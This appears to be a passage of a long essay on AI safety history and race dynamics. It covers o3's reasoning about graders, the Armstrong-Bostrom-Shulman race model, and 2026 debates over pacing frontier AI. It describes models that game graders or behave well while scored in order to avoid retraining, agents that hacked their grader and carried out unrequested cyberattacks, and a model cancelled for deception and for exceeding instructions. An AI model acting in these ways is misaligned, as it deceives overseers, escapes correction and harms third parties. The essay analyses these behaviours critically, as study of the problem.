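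The evidence from o3 suggests that developers can't assume they know a model's goals just because they know what they rewarded. The experiments can reveal a motive in a particular kind of task. But Højmark and colleagues warn that the same model may reason about graders when coding and not in ordinary chat, so even a clear result doesn't establish its motives in general.

### Who does the rewriting?

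Today, developers usually change a model's parameters through training, which keeps whatever changes raise the score, rather than the model rewriting them itself. This removes the safeguard in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, where the AI compares each edit with its present goal and rejects those that conflict with it. For example, o3 had no chance to reject the changes when training made it care more about graders.

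A model might still influence the process by behaving well while being scored. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by giving developers no reason to retrain it. Yudkowsky had hoped an AI would protect its benevolence, but a model with a harmful goal would have the same reason to protect that goal, and the developers would see only good scores.

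Correcting a model after the fact isn't reliable either. If developers punish a reward-seeking model for a particular bad action, it may learn only that graders dislike that action. Attempts to remove knowledge can fail in a similar way. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested methods that developers use to make a model forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most appeared to hide the information instead of removing it, so a model could seem to have forgotten if developers tested only its answers. But looking at neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, so developers have some means of checking their own edits.

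None of this shows what a current model would do if it could choose its own goals. The late version of o3 gives some reason for concern, because its answer might depend on what it thought the grader wanted. It might accept the edit that makes it a better scientist if it believed the grader rewarded discoveries, but refuse if it believed the grader rewarded kindness. With no grader present, its past behaviour would be little help in predicting its choice. A reward-seeking model that helped design its successor's grader would also have a reason to make that grader easy to satisfy. Developers could look for this motive before giving a model such work by repeating the experiment with opposite beliefs about the grader at each stage of training.

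## Does trying to be first reduce the danger or add to it?

Experiments like the one on o3 take time, and a team trying to finish first has a reason to skip them. A plan to protect people by building a safe AI first could therefore make a disaster more likely. People on the Extropians list were already arguing about this in October 2000, when the Singularity Institute was a few months old.

### What Leitl asked the institute

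Leitl had argued for a temporary halt to the most dangerous research, and Atkins had told him that nobody could enforce one. Leitl then made a smaller request, that Atkins and Yudkowsky reassess whether they would end up with the AI they were trying to build, especially if they decided to use evolutionary algorithms.

Atkins replied on 2 October that Leitl must be suffering "serious cognitive dissonance", because his own field, molecular circuitry, promised faster computers that might open Pandora's box. He added that the institute wasn't alone, since de Garis was only waiting for faster processors and Goertzel was building AI for the Internet. He said the institute had no plans to evolve its AI, but he didn't otherwise explain why the AI would turn out as intended. The other projects were a reason to think that stopping the institute would achieve little, but they were no evidence that its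 own AI would be safe.

Leitl answered two days later. He wanted faster hardware so that people could copy their minds into computers, which he thought was about the only thing that could save them in the long run. He said he wasn't responsible if others misused it. He didn't consider the institute much of a threat, because it had few resources, was working on "brittle AI" and had ruled out using evolution. He was more afraid of de Garis, military researchers and people who write evolving computer worms, but he still asked the institute to keep its program offline.

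Leitl and Atkins both defended work they knew might be dangerous, Leitl by citing its purpose and Atkins by saying that others would carry on regardless. Almost anyone else in the field could have defended their own work in the same ways.

In the passage that Atkins forwarded, Goertzel wondered whether anyone could stop a disaster if it was inevitable, and said he intuitively expected things to turn out well. Leitl called him a defeatist and said nobody should rely on intuition in such matters. He wanted "cold, hard numbers" and a serious effort at modelling.

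### Ways to avoid a race

The best-known proposal for stopping was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because small groups might be able to make their products, and those products might copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought countries could verify this, though with difficulty. He also thought scientists should take something like a doctor's oath and speak out when others broke it.

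One of his precedents was biological weapons, which the United States gave up on its own before other countries agreed to a ban in 1972. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Goertzel compared relinquishment with five alternatives. He was considering dangerous technology in general, and feared that destroying all life on Earth would eventually become so easy that somebody would do it.

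| Option | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Renounce advanced technology | Each step brings benefits that most people want, and a few people who refuse them won't change the outcome |
| Change culture so that people are less destructive | Much of the destructiveness is biological |
| Build technical and cultural safeguards | One technology without a safeguard is enough for disaster, and full coverage would need a worldwide police state |
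| Change people's genes or brains | Too many people would refuse |
| Give a less destructive AI power over other dangerous technologies | Nobody knows whether its values would last once it rewrote itself |
| Build an AI that holds back dangerous technology and doesn't improve itself | Whoever builds it will probably use it for their own interests |

Goertzel thought the last three had the best chance and was highly sceptical of the first two. He called the AI in the last row a "Singularity Steward" or "AI Big Brother". Like the "AGI Nanny" that he and Pitt discussed in 2012, it would hold others back without redesigning itself and try to keep people much as they were. He thought this would make it much easier to build than an AI that had to stay benevolent while redesigning itself.

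The Steward's work would be unpleasant, however. It would search huge amounts of surveillance data for people who might develop dangerous technology, and perhaps scan everybody's brain for thoughts about self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. Goertzel imagined that, in return, poverty would end and people would live as they liked in small city-states. Selected scientists would study more advanced AI very slowly, and need the agreement of the Steward and the vast majority of people before going further.

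He saw politics as the main problem and suggested two ways around it. Either the world's political systems would have to become more rational and ethical, or a small group with good intentions would have to build the Steward itself. Yet he also wrote that he didn't want a tiny research team to make such decisions on its own.

Building a Steward doesn't avoid a race either, because its makers have to finish before anyone else builds something dangerous. Goertzel wanted researchers to study AIs below the human level quickly but carefully, explain the results to the public, and only then choose between a Steward and a self-improving AI. He wanted to move quickly because he expected trouble if people got advanced nanotechnology and genetic engineering first. He doubted that anyone could guarantee people the option of living as they did now, and thought researchers should admit this and try to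 persuade them that the risk was worth taking. He listed the alternatives as lying to people or going ahead against their will.

### What a race does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, supplied some of the modelling that Leitl had wanted, although their numbers are assumptions and not measurements. The model works like this:

1. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *µ*.
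2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

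Skill matters most when *µ* is high, and a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions when *µ* is low. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. The table shows why they don't remain fully safe:

| Team A's safety | Team B's safety | A's chance of finishing first | A's chance of finishing first safely |
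|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 24% |

Team A gains by cutting its safety to 90%, so Team B does the same, and both are worse off than when they started. They keep cutting until they reach 50%, where neither gains from a further cut. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and neither team is more likely to finish first than it was at the start.

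In the general case with *n* teams, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, where *s* is the level of safety. But the cut reduces the team's chance of success by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the team chooses full safety.

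This explains why more teams usually make a race more dangerous. With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it loses less by cutting its precautions, while the gain from cutting is the same as before. The formulas for *µ* = 1 give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
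| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. At an enmity of 1, the leader cuts its safety until the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions. If the leader's capability is 0.1 higher, this leaves its safety at 10%. A big lead would let it be much safer, but the average lead between two teams is only a third, which gives the 67% in the table.

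More teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. In their model, halving the enmity between two teams that don't know their capabilities removes the risk altogether. They warn that hiding capabilities can make a race safer but also makes trust harder to build.

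The model assumes that every team will trade safety for a better chance of winning. The plan from 2000 depended on a team that wouldn't, and it is easy to add one to the example with two ignorant teams and a 50% risk:

- If a third team joins and always takes full precautions, it wins only about 4% of the time. The other two respond to the extra competition by cutting their safety from 50% to 48%. The risk of disaster hardly changes, at 49.9%.
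- If one of the original teams becomes fully careful instead, its rival can relax. The rival's best choice is a safety level of 82%. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to 12%.

On these assumptions, careful people do far more good by reforming a team than by starting another. A new team would do better if it were much more capable than its rivals, as Yudkowsky hoped his would be. The danger is also lower than the model predicts if the first powerful AI doesn't decide everything, because a team can then finish second and still do well.

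### How one careful team became several

Shulman contributed to the race model while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. MIRI had set out to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one, and it was now helping to explain why racing was dangerous. It had also turned from building an AI to studying the theory of how to make one safe. In 2020 it said that its main line of research had largely failed, and in January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

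In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it. Yudkowsky had once planned to evade regulation, but he and Soares now want a worldwide halt and international monitoring of even fairly small collections of advanced chips, a system very like the Turing Police.

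Meanwhile, other people had taken up the idea that careful builders should lead. Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and later studied under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders had met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through the Singularity Institute's annual summit. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology.

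OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In a May 2015 email, later made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". When OpenAI announced its founding that December, it made the point more politely, saying the world would need a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

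OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the outcome, because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. It also warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. To prevent this, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

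That promise works only if OpenAI trusts the other project. Another email from the lawsuit shows little trust even among the founders, which the race model would class as high enmity. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", but they also objected to a structure for OpenAI that would have let Musk become a dictator himself.

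Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's published constitution for its Claude models calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the field to less careful ones. Amodei (2026) describes a more limited aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic is supposed to show that careful methods work and then get other companies to copy them. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" and says it doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

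For example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Wanting careful people to lead produced a series of competing companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but these events did happen. Other people would probably have built large language models without these companies, since Google researchers invented the transformer and computers were improving anyway. But it would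 probably have taken longer, with fewer people working on safety. Nobody can say with confidence whether the faster progress or the additional safety work had the larger effect.

### Whether to stay or leave in 2026

By autumn 2026 the heads of the leading companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them.

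Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the Internet with a lasting botnet. This resembles Leitl's old fear of worms on the Net, except that a company had deliberately built and trained the agents.

Amodei had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models had become so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as the extra decade did in the earlier example of a 10-year and a 20-year project. He proposed three steps:

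1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

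Some people who had joined companies to make AI safer had already left. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same period, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that this time important staff who were staying publicly endorsed the warning that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

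On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He acknowledged good reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as a fact and tried to do their own work as safely as possible.

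In the race model, safety staff who make a company take more precautions can reduce the danger a great deal, as when one of the two teams became fully careful. Staff who only help it finish sooner increase its capability but not its precautions. The same person may do both, for example by making an AI model more obedient, which makes it safer but also easier to sell. Some people also have more influence than others. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, said he was joining to help design Claude's character and constitution, which could directly affect its goals.

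If many careful people leave, the companies may become more reckless. Bengio responds partly that these people could do better work elsewhere. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero is also an attempt by careful people to build a safe system, but it has no shareholders and isn't trying to sell a product before its rivals do. It will have much less money than the largest companies, and it could finish too late to affect what they build.

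The best recent evidence for the companies' side is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

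So a company at the front of a race can give up a valuable product because of a safety test. OpenAI could probably bear the loss, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. Holding back for a year while rivals sold something better would be harder. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company shouldn't make it.

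Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar objection to Amodei's plan, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, so an agreement might well preserve the leaders' positions. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defended the companies' sincerity. The companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future.

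Alexander's evidence is good, but a person can sincerely fear AI and still be wrong about whether their own company makes it safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job.

Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He considers it infeasible, doesn't want to lose the benefits of AI, and thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In November he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on an open letter that also asked for AI breaches to be made public. Some of the best-known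 scientists in the field were now asking for the regulator that Leitl had suggested tentatively with "perhaps there should be one."

### Racing an accident or racing a rival

The original reason for building a safe machine intelligence first was that a mind nobody designed or understood might appear. A careful team trying to build a safe one before that happens doesn't make the accident come sooner, and other people can watch for it with detectors like those Hughes proposed.

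By 2026 the usual reason for trying to be first was that another company or country might otherwise build AI sooner. Atkins was already moving towards this reason in 2000, when he named de Garis and Goertzel. De Garis was a rival, but he also fitted the older worry about AI emerging unplanned, because he planned to evolve circuits that he couldn't inspect. In his 2015 email, Altman argued only that somebody other than Google should build AI first, and gave no reason to think that Google would build one by accident.

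When the race is against a rival, the rival can make the same argument for being first. Professor Yoshua Bengio wrote that each American company believes it must win because only it would use AI morally. Each company's attempt to stay ahead gives the others a reason to hurry, so the race partly creates the danger used to justify it. In a speech at the UN Security Council in September, Bengio said the companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but described themselves as locked in a race to make them more powerful.

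Governments use the argument too. Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that the United States should keep its controls on chip exports while seeking China's cooperation on safety. This is a serious reason for a country not to stop alone, because a rival with a wide lead could use AI to dominate others even if the AI worked perfectly. Bengio rejects it as a reason to race because he thinks neither the United States nor China is ready to build such AI safely, in which case it would matter little which of them built it first.

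Bengio's historical example is discouraging, however. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and within a year the plan had failed because neither side would leave the race first. By November 2026 the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't slow either side down, but it could help each learn what has gone wrong on the other. In the race model, knowing a rival's capability usually increases the danger, but the model leaves out the chance to check a rival's precautions and respond to them. Inspectors and evaluators would provide that chance, and a country that could see its rival slowing down would have less reason to hurry.
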